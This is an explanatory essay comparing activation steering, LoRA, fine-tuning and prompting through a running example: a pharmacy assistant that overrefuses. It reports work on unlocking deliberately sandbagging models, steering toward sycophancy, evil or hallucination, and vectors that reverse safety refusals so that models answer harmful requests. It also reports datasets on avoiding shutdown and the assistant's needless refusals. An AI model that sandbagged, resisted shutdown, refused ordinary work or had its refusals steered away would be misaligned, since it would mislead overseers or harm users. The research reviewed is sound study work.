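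Their explanation is that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many of its computations. Training finds a vector that points toward the concept, and this changes everything that depends on the concept at once, including how the model describes itself. To support this, they trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA, and these produced the broad effects at least as well as LoRA did. For the function and city tasks, they added a constant vector only at the code name, so its position varied with the code name's.

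A fixed vector made by averaging what a LoRA had added worked less reliably than the LoRA itself. The comparison of directions covers only adapters on a single layer, while most people who use LoRA train it on many layers. For the function and city tasks, LoRA on all layers barely produced the broad effects, perhaps because it overfitted.

A constant vector can cause behavior that varies with the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector to the last token every time, and the model took risks almost only when the phrase was there. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up information from the trigger phrase when there is one.

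Suppose the pharmacy chooses LoRA and trains on casual dosage questions with helpful answers. The adapter might learn to recognize casual questions, or it might learn little more than a general shift away from caution, which would also affect answers to a customer who asks about sedating a relative. The engineers could check by recording what the adapter adds to the model's activations on unrelated text. If it adds the same direction there too, they have effectively trained a steering vector and should expect it to act on every message.

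### Why the place where one steers matters

Most fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, with nonlinear steps between them, so the exact identities do not apply. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how closely steering can approximate this kind of fine-tuning. Their first-order analysis assumes that all changes are small and ignores the products of two small changes, just as one might approximate 1.01 × 1.01 as 1.02.

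They start from the multilayer perceptron in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which has three weight matrices:

m = φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

MLP(x) = W_down m

Two matrices each multiply the activation x. The nonlinear function φ is applied to one of the results, and ⊙ multiplies this by the other result entry by entry to give m. The third matrix, W_down, maps m to the output.

Steering before the multilayer perceptron changes x by a small amount Δx. This shifts W_gate x by W_gate Δx and W_up x by W_up Δx. Fine-tuning the first two matrices shifts the same quantities, by (ΔW_gate)x and (ΔW_up)x, so to first order the two methods act through the same paths. But fine-tuning can also change W_down, which adds the term

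(ΔW_down)m

and steering before the multilayer perceptron has no counterpart to it. Steering after the multilayer perceptron can supply the missing term, because it adds to the output directly.

Adila and colleagues call this the only difference between the two formulas, which is true of their form. But a single Δx would have to reproduce the effects of both ΔW_gate and ΔW_up, and such a Δx may not exist. Steering the input can therefore fail to match fine-tuning even when W_down stays the same.

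Steering the output of the multilayer perceptron still misses part of the layer's output. In a Llama 3.2 model, the perceptron's output was only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output, and the rest came from the attention heads and the residual stream. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole layer, which they call a block, when the attention and perceptron outputs have both been added to the residual stream. Steering at that point can also imitate the changes that fine-tuning makes to attention.

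In the plain transformer described earlier, a fixed vector has the same effect whether the operator adds it just before or just after the layer adds its output to the stream, because both steps are additions. The position matters when the vector depends on the activation, because the activation after the whole layer contains more information than the output of the multilayer perceptron alone.

Their method uses exactly this kind of push. At every layer it replaces the activation h with

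h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ reduces the activation to a few numbers, eight in the main experiments, and W₂ expands them again. Gradient descent trains both matrices on examples of the task, as in LoRA. In the linear version, which leaves out φ, the result is eight learned directions per layer, each with a strength that depends on the input. None of this resembles subtracting two averages, so the accuracy figures below say little about what the pharmacy's mean-difference vector could do.

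### What each method cannot express alone

The linear version can't be stored in the layer's weights, even though it multiplies the activation by a matrix. It multiplies the whole residual stream, including the part that passes through the layer unchanged, and no weight matrix in the layer acts on that part.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that adds ReLU(x) to x. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer doubles positive inputs and leaves negative inputs alone. Suppose the task is to triple positive inputs and double negative ones:

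- Changing the weight that multiplies ReLU(x) affects only positive inputs. It can triple them, but the negative ones stay as they are.
- Steering after the layer multiplies everything by the same factor. Doubling the negative inputs would make the positive ones four times as large.
- Using both works. The weight change makes the layer multiply positive inputs by 1.5 instead of 2, and steering then doubles everything.

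The example shows that steering and fine-tuning have different limits, and that steering isn't simply fine-tuning with fewer parameters. However, it permits weight changes only after the ReLU. Full fine-tuning of a deep model can change many more weights, so the example doesn't prove that there is a practical task full fine-tuning can't learn.

If so, training both together should help. But the steering part and the LoRA part tended to learn the same directions early in training. Adila and colleagues prevented this by forcing the two to write along perpendicular directions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the combination beat both full fine-tuning and LoRA for two of three models. But on Winogrande, which tests which noun a sentence refers to, it scored 59.3% with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 64.3% for a LoRA with slightly more parameters.

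### How close trained steering comes

Adila and colleagues compared their method with full fine-tuning on four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and six benchmarks. BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge test reading and common sense, GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics, and ListOps tests long nested operations on lists. Averaged across the benchmarks, steering after the block came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters.

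Contrary to the paper's summary, steering didn't always beat LoRA. It did better on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B it averaged 0.9 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA averaged 0.8 points above.

A simpler variant, more relevant to ordinary steering, trains one vector per layer that stays the same for every input. On average, it scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 points below on Gemma 3 1B, with the other two models in between. Its largest shortfall was 11.8 points, on ListOps with Qwen 3 4B. A well-trained constant vector can therefore recover much of what fine-tuning achieves, but letting the vector vary with the input recovers more.

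Adila and colleagues warn that their theory is local and may break down when the changes are large. In their experiments on Qwen 3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, including the nonlinear function φ made little difference, as one would expect if a linear approximation were good enough. But Hewitt trained a single vector to steer toward a different task at each strength, which shows how badly a first-order prediction can fail when the changes are larger. The theory is better at explaining where to steer than at predicting what a particular vector will do.

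### Turning a fine-tune into a vector

An operator who already has a LoRA can also try to convert it into a steering vector. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply the LoRA's weight change by a number s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. They calculate how fast the activation at a chosen layer changes as s begins to rise from zero. This rate of change is a vector, which they use to steer the model toward the fine-tuned behavior.

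The rate differs between inputs, so they average it over many inputs. Suppose that raising s from 0 to 0.01 moves the pharmacy assistant's activation by (0.02, 0.01) on one message and by (0.04, −0.01) on another. Dividing by 0.01 gives rates of (2, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (3, 0). Steering with that average at full strength moves the activation by (3, 0) on both messages, which isn't quite right for either.

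Kunda and colleagues bound two kinds of error. The first is curvature, which arises because the LoRA's effect may not stay proportional to s. Its bound grows with the square of the strength. The second comes from averaging, and its bound is small if the rate hardly varies between inputs. The conversion should therefore suit adapters like those of Wang and colleagues, which add nearly the same direction to every text. An adapter that treats slang and formal questions differently would lose that distinction when converted.

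The purpose of converting LoRAs into steering vectors is to combine behaviors. Researchers can already merge several fine-tunes by adding their weight changes, and *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also subtracts one fine-tune from another to isolate a behavior. But steering vectors from separate sources often interfere with each other when added together. Kunda and colleagues report that vectors converted from LoRAs control both single and combined behaviors more accurately than existing steering methods. They also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of merging LoRAs that keeps the two errors small so that the merged result converts well.

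Applying the converted vector takes little compute, but the operator still has to train the LoRA first. The method makes sense for the pharmacy mainly if it already has several fine-tunes and wants to adjust their strengths separately while the assistant runs.

### Matching fine-tuning without examples of the behavior

Mean-difference steering needs activations recorded while the model behaves as desired. These may not exist if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) introduces ActFlow, a method for constructing the missing activations from a few correct answers.

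The tests used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model was locked once with a prompt telling it to underperform and once with a LoRA that trained it to answer well only when given a password. The six locked models averaged 5% correct on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four possible answers. Guessing would give 25%, so the models must have been using their knowledge to avoid the right answers.

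ActFlow begins with 40 questions and their correct answers. For each question, Tan and colleagues take the locked model's scores for the four answers and set target scores in which the correct answer scores 5 higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. They then look for a single vector that moves the scores toward these targets when added to every question's activations at one layer. They build the vector in small steps, calculating at each step how the scores respond to changes in the activations.

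Many vectors would reach the targets exactly, because Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers per activation and the 40 questions supply only 160 scores. The version that worked best moves only along the five directions that affect the scores most, rather than matching the targets exactly. It did better on new questions than the exact version in 16 of 18 comparisons. Tan and colleagues suspect that the weaker directions fit peculiarities of the 40 questions.

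To use the result on a new question, they remove the activation's component along the vector and add a fixed amount of the vector in its place. These two steps are the projection and the constant push from the start of this section, applied to the residual stream.

Average accuracy on new questions rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning with LoRA reached 88%, and the unlocked models 92%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the LoRA had 10.1 million trained parameters, about 3,000 times as many numbers as the vector.

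The vector was nearly perpendicular to the one that Tan and colleagues got by comparing honest and sandbagging activations, but it unlocked two of the password-trained models on which the honest vector failed. In the function task, Wang and colleagues' trained vectors also bore little resemblance to the mean difference, or to one another when training started from different random numbers. Vectors pointing in unrelated directions can thus produce the same answers, so a steering vector can match a fine-tune's results without reproducing what the fine-tune does inside the model.

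The task here was easier than those fine-tuning is often used for, because the locked models already contained the scientific knowledge. The pharmacy's overrefusal looks like the same sort of problem, since the assistant answers the ibuprofen question correctly when a customer phrases it formally. The veterinary products are a different problem, because steering along one direction is unlikely to supply the dose of a worming tablet if the model never learned it.

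## How the three methods compare on the behavior they were built for

Trained steering can come within a percentage point of full fine-tuning on reading and mathematics tests. But the pharmacy wants to change how its assistant behaves, which it could also do by writing a better prompt. In tests that keep conditions the same, prompting usually beats simple steering vectors. Some trained steering methods now match or beat prompting, although their answers tend to stray further from the question.

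### The AxBench ranking

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues used to score the different kinds of steering vector, was also the first large benchmark to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. The model has to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts come from the labels of autoencoder features and can be as narrow as "terms related to apple trees".

Prompting scored highest and fine-tuning second, and Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind both. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2 over four sets of 500 concepts, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, the best of the steering vectors. The table shows the scores on two of those sets, one for each Gemma 2 model. It also includes three newer methods.

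| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS vector (2025) | Activations | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | Activations | 0.742 | 1.091 |
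| A-PSR (2026) | Activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Fine-tuning ranks second on these two sets only if LoReFT counts as fine-tuning. LoReFT is short for low-rank representation fine-tuning, but it is a form of steering because it trains an edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. LoRA, which does change the weights, scored slightly below the steering method ReFT-r1 on the larger model. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that prompting beat the other methods than that changing weights works better than changing activations.

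AxBench's poor result for sparse autoencoders is also in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same three grades and argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### What the score rewards

AxBench picks the instructions at random, so a model may have to mention apple trees while explaining a programming error. The model can therefore gain points by inserting a concept where it makes no sense.

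Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its grades for concept, instruction and fluency. A clear, correct answer that leaves out the apple trees gets grades of 0, 2 and 2, so it scores zero. An answer that mentions them awkwardly but is otherwise as good gets 1, 2 and 2 and scores 1.5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same scoring and instructs the judge to grade the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence".

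*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) defends the score as strict because the harmonic mean heavily penalizes any method that forces in a concept at the expense of coherence. The score does heavily penalize garbled answers and answers that ignore the instruction, and the top concept grade also requires the concept to be integrated naturally. But none of the three grades depends on whether the concept belongs in the answer.

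The pharmacy has a different aim, which is to stop its assistant from doing something that makes no sense. A high AxBench score shows that a method can strongly change a model's behavior, but not that customers would get better answers.

### How trained steering caught up

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap with RePS, a training method described in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely when the operator adds the vector, and the plain answer more likely when the operator removes the vector's direction. An earlier method of this kind kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops that restriction because many of the desired answers, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, are very improbable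 under the original model.

In six tests on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, a single RePS vector reached 82% or 83% of prompting's score four times. It beat prompting only once, by 0.756 to 0.698, on the smallest model. On the largest, Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.547, the vector 1.269 and a LoRA trained with RePS 0.982. The LoRA might have scored higher with a more thorough search for training settings.

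Tuning seems to have mattered more than the new objective. In AxBench, vectors trained only to raise the probability of the example answers averaged 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues retrained such vectors, varying the steering strength at random during training and searching over many settings, and the average on the same four sets rose to 0.650. RePS raised it to 0.720. A low score in the original ranking may therefore reflect how a method was tuned as much as what it can do.

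They also tested suppression, which is closer to what the pharmacy needs. The prompts encouraged a concept, and each method had to keep it out of the answer. Prompting scored highest in all six tests, between 1.26 and 1.45, while RePS vectors scored between 0.83 and 1.21. The vectors did better only when users tried to override the system prompt.

Other researchers got past prompting by imitating it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same answers with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens, such as those at sentence breaks, and barely at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method instead computes a strength for each token:

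h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

Here h is the token's activation, z is the steering vector, and w, b and z are learned during training. If w = (1, 0) and b = −1, a token with activation (3, 1) gets a push of strength 2, while a token with activation (1, 3) gets none. The strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer and learns to reproduce the activations the prompt would have produced.

A-PSR beat prompting on both AxBench sets in the table. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, had already done so by a smaller margin.

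Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They set the steering strength so that the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. On a 100-point scale of how strongly the answers expressed the traits, A-PSR scored about one point higher than prompting on two Llama models and 12 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B. Difference in means at a single layer scored 29 to 35, while prompting scored 72 to 96. If the pharmacy's engineers only subtract two averages, they should expect scores closer to the lower range.

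Prompting still worked better than steering on some formatting instructions, such as writing without commas. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted, compared with 71.9% under the best steering method. Part of that gap comes from instructions that include a number, such as how many sections to write, because a single vector can't specify the number.

Combining prompting with steering gave the best results. With the instruction in the prompt and a single-layer version of the steering added, Gemma 2 9B reached 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Three other models gained 16 to 24 points over prompting alone, but their answers became 2 to 6 points less coherent.

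### Whether the answers still address the question

A-PSR leads on AxBench because it expresses the concept more. On the 2-billion-parameter model, its concept grade was 1.064, against 0.719 for prompting, but its grade for relevance to the instruction fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the larger model, relevance fell less, from 1.858 to 1.743.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, under one procedure. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B with English instructions. Each figure is the change from the unmodified model in one grade, scored out of 2.

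| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

LoRA, full fine-tuning and A-PSR all increased expression of the concept more than either prompt did, but they also reduced relevance more than the better prompt did. Full fine-tuning reduced it the most, though its figures cover only 13 concepts, while those for the other methods cover 50. Difference in means had the worst ratio of gain to loss, because it reduced relevance and fluency almost as much as it increased expression of the concept.

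The better of the two prompts, a short text that a language model wrote for each concept, lost about a third as much relevance as the fixed template. Prompting's strong record therefore depends on a person or model writing the prompt carefully.

Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics and safety. No steering method on either of their two models expressed the concept more than the better prompt without also causing more side effects. The average weights all side effects equally, and some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, so an operator who cares about only a few abilities could reach a different conclusion.

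### Steering summaries of real documents

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers, a more ordinary task than a concept test with random instructions. They built each difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in thirteen open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

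Steering worked for everything except toxicity, which safety-trained models produced only at very high steering strengths. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt asking for optimism raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Larger models responded better to both methods, but prompting improved more with size, and on the largest models the two were about equal.

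Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Steering reduced quality in every model at strengths above 2, and toxicity steering did so above 1. The models first made up facts that fitted the target, so a summary steered toward good news might report some that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target until the text became incoherent. Larger models tolerated stronger steering, and steering for readability caused fewer invented facts than steering for sentiment.

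The first stage is more dangerous for a pharmacy because a fluent answer with an invented dose looks normal, while a looping answer is obviously broken.

Combining the methods worked best here too. On Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment to 0.5. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough, well below the level at which quality suffered. The combination also produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths, which neither method could do alone, so the added control also makes harmful uses more effective.

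### Which behaviors respond to steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the pharmacy's model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward 50 behaviors. For each behavior, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the average grades for the four categories they report.

| Kind of behavior | Example | Steering | Prompting |
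|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely in the fifth category, style and format. Steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and a prompt that names her lets the model retrieve them. This explanation is plausible, but they steered at only one layer and acknowledge that other layers might work better for the harder behaviors. It is also unclear which model they prompted for the baseline, because the main text lists Llama 3.1 8B and an appendix caption lists Llama 2 70B. They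 planned to compare fine-tuning as well but report no results for it.

If that is right, overrefusal is a good candidate for steering, because caution is a disposition. Steering can also strengthen undesirable behaviors such as hallucination, which it increased by more than 60 points over prompting, one of the largest gains in the study.

As steering strength increased, the target behavior grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded as the answers became too incoherent to express anything. Coherence and relevance fell from the start, so answers had already lost some quality by the time the behavior peaked. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged about 80 and 88. The steered averages apparently include strengths well past the peak, so a carefully chosen strength should do less harm.

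Steering vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose and broke down at a higher strength. About ten examples were enough to find the direction, but removing enough noise to steer strongly took a hundred or more. The detailed results cover only one behavior, speaking as a vegan advocate, so the exact numbers may not apply to others.

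The engineers can't skip this testing by inspecting the vector. Across the 50 behaviors, a larger difference between the positive and negative examples was not associated with better control. The correlation was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Eight criteria for choosing a method

Strength of effect is only one reason to choose a method. Ostermann and colleagues rated ten methods of adaptation on eight criteria by reviewing published work, without running experiments of their own. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, and a minus means that they report a limitation or cost. A zero can mean that the evidence is mixed, that there is little of it, or that results depend on the task. Six of the methods bear on the pharmacy's choice, with full fine-tuning and training on human feedback sharing a column:

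| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning, human feedback | LoRA | Difference-based steering | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable results on similar inputs) | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization (works in new settings) | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability (combines with other changes) | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
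| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + |

Some of these ratings are based on measurements. Prompting gets a zero for reliability because experiments have shown that prompts with the same meaning can give quite different results. Difference-based steering gets a plus for data efficiency partly because one study found that its results stop improving after about 80 to 100 pairs of examples.

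Other ratings in the table are judgments. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely test reversibility, because the answer usually seems obvious. They cite no study for their ratings of prompting's composability and usability, and they say there is too little research on steering's usability for a structured evaluation. They base LoRA's zero for specificity on a description of how LoRA works, and cite no test of what else it changes. They call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". The table has no row for auditability, so it can't help a compliance officer.

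A few entries are open to challenge. Full fine-tuning gets a minus for reversibility on the grounds that undoing it means retraining from the base model, but an operator who kept the original weights could reload them. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although the same paper's text describes combining several LoRAs cleanly as a challenge.

The pharmacy should be most careful with difference-based steering's plus for specificity. That rating rests mainly on the finding that steering lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 2% to 4%. A model can keep its general knowledge and still answer the wrong question, as it often did in Yang and colleagues' tests. MMLU also doesn't test whether an assistant that now answers more questions about ibuprofen would still refuse a customer who wants to sedate a relative.

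## Whether the change survives when conditions shift

Steering vectors usually keep much of their effect when only the wording of a prompt changes, but they fail for some behaviors and have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. In direct comparisons, weight changes have often carried over to new conditions better than steering vectors. Prompts can become less effective in long conversations, but an operator can repeat them.

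### How a steering vector can miss

In the two-number example, the assistant's refusals differed from its answers along v = (2, 1), so subtracting v made refusals less likely. Suppose the chain starts selling veterinary medicines, and in questions about animals the refusals differ from the answers along (−1, 2) instead. The dot product of the two directions is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Subtracting αv therefore doesn't shift the activations along the new direction, however large α is. Doubling α could add side effects without reducing these refusals.

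A vector can also lose only part of its effect, or have the opposite effect. If the new direction were (1, 2), subtracting v would still have 80% of its full effect. If it were (−2, 1), subtracting v would have 60% of its full effect in the opposite direction, and the assistant would refuse more questions about worming tablets than before.

In a real model, the angle between two vectors only partly indicates whether a vector will still work under new conditions, as ActFlow's vector showed, so researchers have to test the vector under those conditions.

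### The first systematic test

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of steering vectors under prompts they were not built for. The test applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets on traits such as narcissism, interest in science and the desire to avoid being shut down.

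For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths (α) from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. For example, if the difference is −1 at α = −1, 0.5 at α = 0 and 2 at α = 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the behavior less likely.

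Much of the unreliability was already present with the original prompt. Steerability varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that the vector would not favor one letter. Even so, in some datasets the models were easier to steer when the desired answer was (B), and in others when it was (A). Whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" made a similar difference. Balanced examples can keep one letter from dominating the vector, but they don't guarantee that the vector works equally well for both.

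To create a distribution shift, they added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They built some vectors with the ordinary prompt, then applied them when the user's message contained such a sentence. They built others with a system prompt that encouraged the behavior, then applied them when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

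The vectors generalized reasonably well to the new prompt. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering became weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, so switching models may do little to help an operator whose vector fails. Trying other layers didn't fix the worst datasets either.

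Vectors also transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behavior and the success of the transfer. It is still inconvenient for operators, who usually steer a model because they want something it doesn't normally do. If the pharmacy's new system prompt changes how often the unsteered assistant refuses, that is a reason to rebuild the vector.

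These tests covered only a narrow shift. The added sentences named the behavior outright, and the questions stayed in the same multiple-choice format. Customers' slang or a new product line is a different kind of shift.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the activations. In their tests of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. This includes any fall in the score difference, however small, so far fewer than a third of the model's answers may have changed.

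Two measurements predicted success. One is how closely the individual pairs of examples agree on a direction. Suppose two pairs of pharmacy messages both give a difference of (2, 1). Their average is also (2, 1), so both point exactly along it. Differences of (4, −1) and (0, 3) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.76 and 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the average describes neither pair well. Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the wrong way.

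The other measurement is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. The examples formed two tight clusters in easily steered datasets and overlapping clusters in poorly steered ones.

This seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviors, in which greater separation did not predict better control, but the two studies measured different things. A large gap between two averages may not separate the examples well if they are widely scattered, and Braun and colleagues accounted for the scatter. They also scored a choice between two answers, while Bas and Novak graded free text. An engineer can treat overlapping clusters as a warning that steering may work poorly, but well-separated clusters don't guarantee good answers to customers.

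Rewording the training prompts helped little. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples, and no type clearly performed best. Vectors built from the same questions had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet performed similarly. Braun (2025) attributes the problem to the method itself in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments. Braun argues that a single fixed vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents the behavior, which limits how much better examples can help.

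### New wording and new sources of examples

The best transfer results come from very simple tasks. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested twelve word tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or plural, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?" for opposites. Nadaf built a vector from each template and tried it on the other seven, which gave 4,032 combinations.

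For most tasks where steering worked at all, changing the template reduced accuracy only slightly. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on opposites was 73.8% with the original template and 74.4% with the others. It fell further on past tenses, from 89.2% to 79.3%, and on translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Vectors transferred at least as well from a natural sentence to a formal or symbolic template as they did between two templates of the same style. A vector that transferred badly had usually worked badly on its original template too.

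Comparing the vectors' directions barely helped predict transfer. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most about 1% more of the variation in accuracy. This gives the pharmacy another reason to test an old vector on new messages instead of comparing it with a newly built one.

The test conditions favored steering in two ways. Nadaf reported accuracy at the best layer and strength, which an operator can't choose separately for each message. Every template also contained a word that hinted at the task. A customer who types "how much ibuprofen til its too much lol" gives no such hint about the behavior the pharmacy wants.

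The source of the examples can matter more than the template. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) proposed building the vector from the model's fine-tuning data, because those data shaped its refusals. It proved that such a vector takes the shortest route from refusing to answering if the activations form a regular, ellipse-shaped cloud that splits cleanly along one of its axes.

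The test used Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. The control was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no known overlap with those data. Each steering vector came from 128 refusals and 128 answers. The score is the share of test prompts for which at least one steering strength reversed the model's usual behavior, making it answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
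|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| CoCoNot, used in training | Yes | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| CoCoNot, left out | No | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| HH-RLHF | No | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 73.0% | 66.7% |

Tülu's three training sources averaged 6.6 points higher than the others on Tülu, but about 9 points higher on Llama, which had no special connection to them. In CoCoNot, the cleanest comparison, the examples Tülu had trained on did no better than those left out. Without Do-Not-Answer, Tülu's gap shrinks to about one point. The results show that some datasets make better vectors than others, but give little reason to think that a model's own training data are special.

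Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on and build vectors from those. On Tülu, this worked about as well as choosing examples at random, or slightly better. On Llama, it worked worse, and the result was 48.9% with one scoring method, compared with 94.3% for random choices. A pharmacy that doesn't know its model's training data would do better to build vectors from several sources of examples and test them on recent customer messages.

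An operator can also decide in advance how to handle unfamiliar messages. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that compares each prompt's activation with those of a reference set of familiar prompts. The gate leaves the steering strength unchanged for familiar prompts, lowers it as prompts become less typical, and turns steering off for any prompt less typical than everything in the reference set. This limits the harm a misdirected vector can do, but when customers adopt new slang, the pharmacy's assistant would return to its original behavior, including the needless refusals.

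### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, ICLR 2026) borrows the idea of contrasting examples but applies it to weights. Its method, contrastive weight steering, changes the stored weights, so it is a form of fine-tuning despite its name.

The procedure starts with a model that answers simple questions under two system prompts, one asking for a trait such as sycophancy and one asking for its opposite. Fierro and Roger then remove the system prompts and train one LoRA on each set of answers. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, the direction is

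w = θ₊ − θ₋

and the operator adds or subtracts a multiple of w from the original weights.

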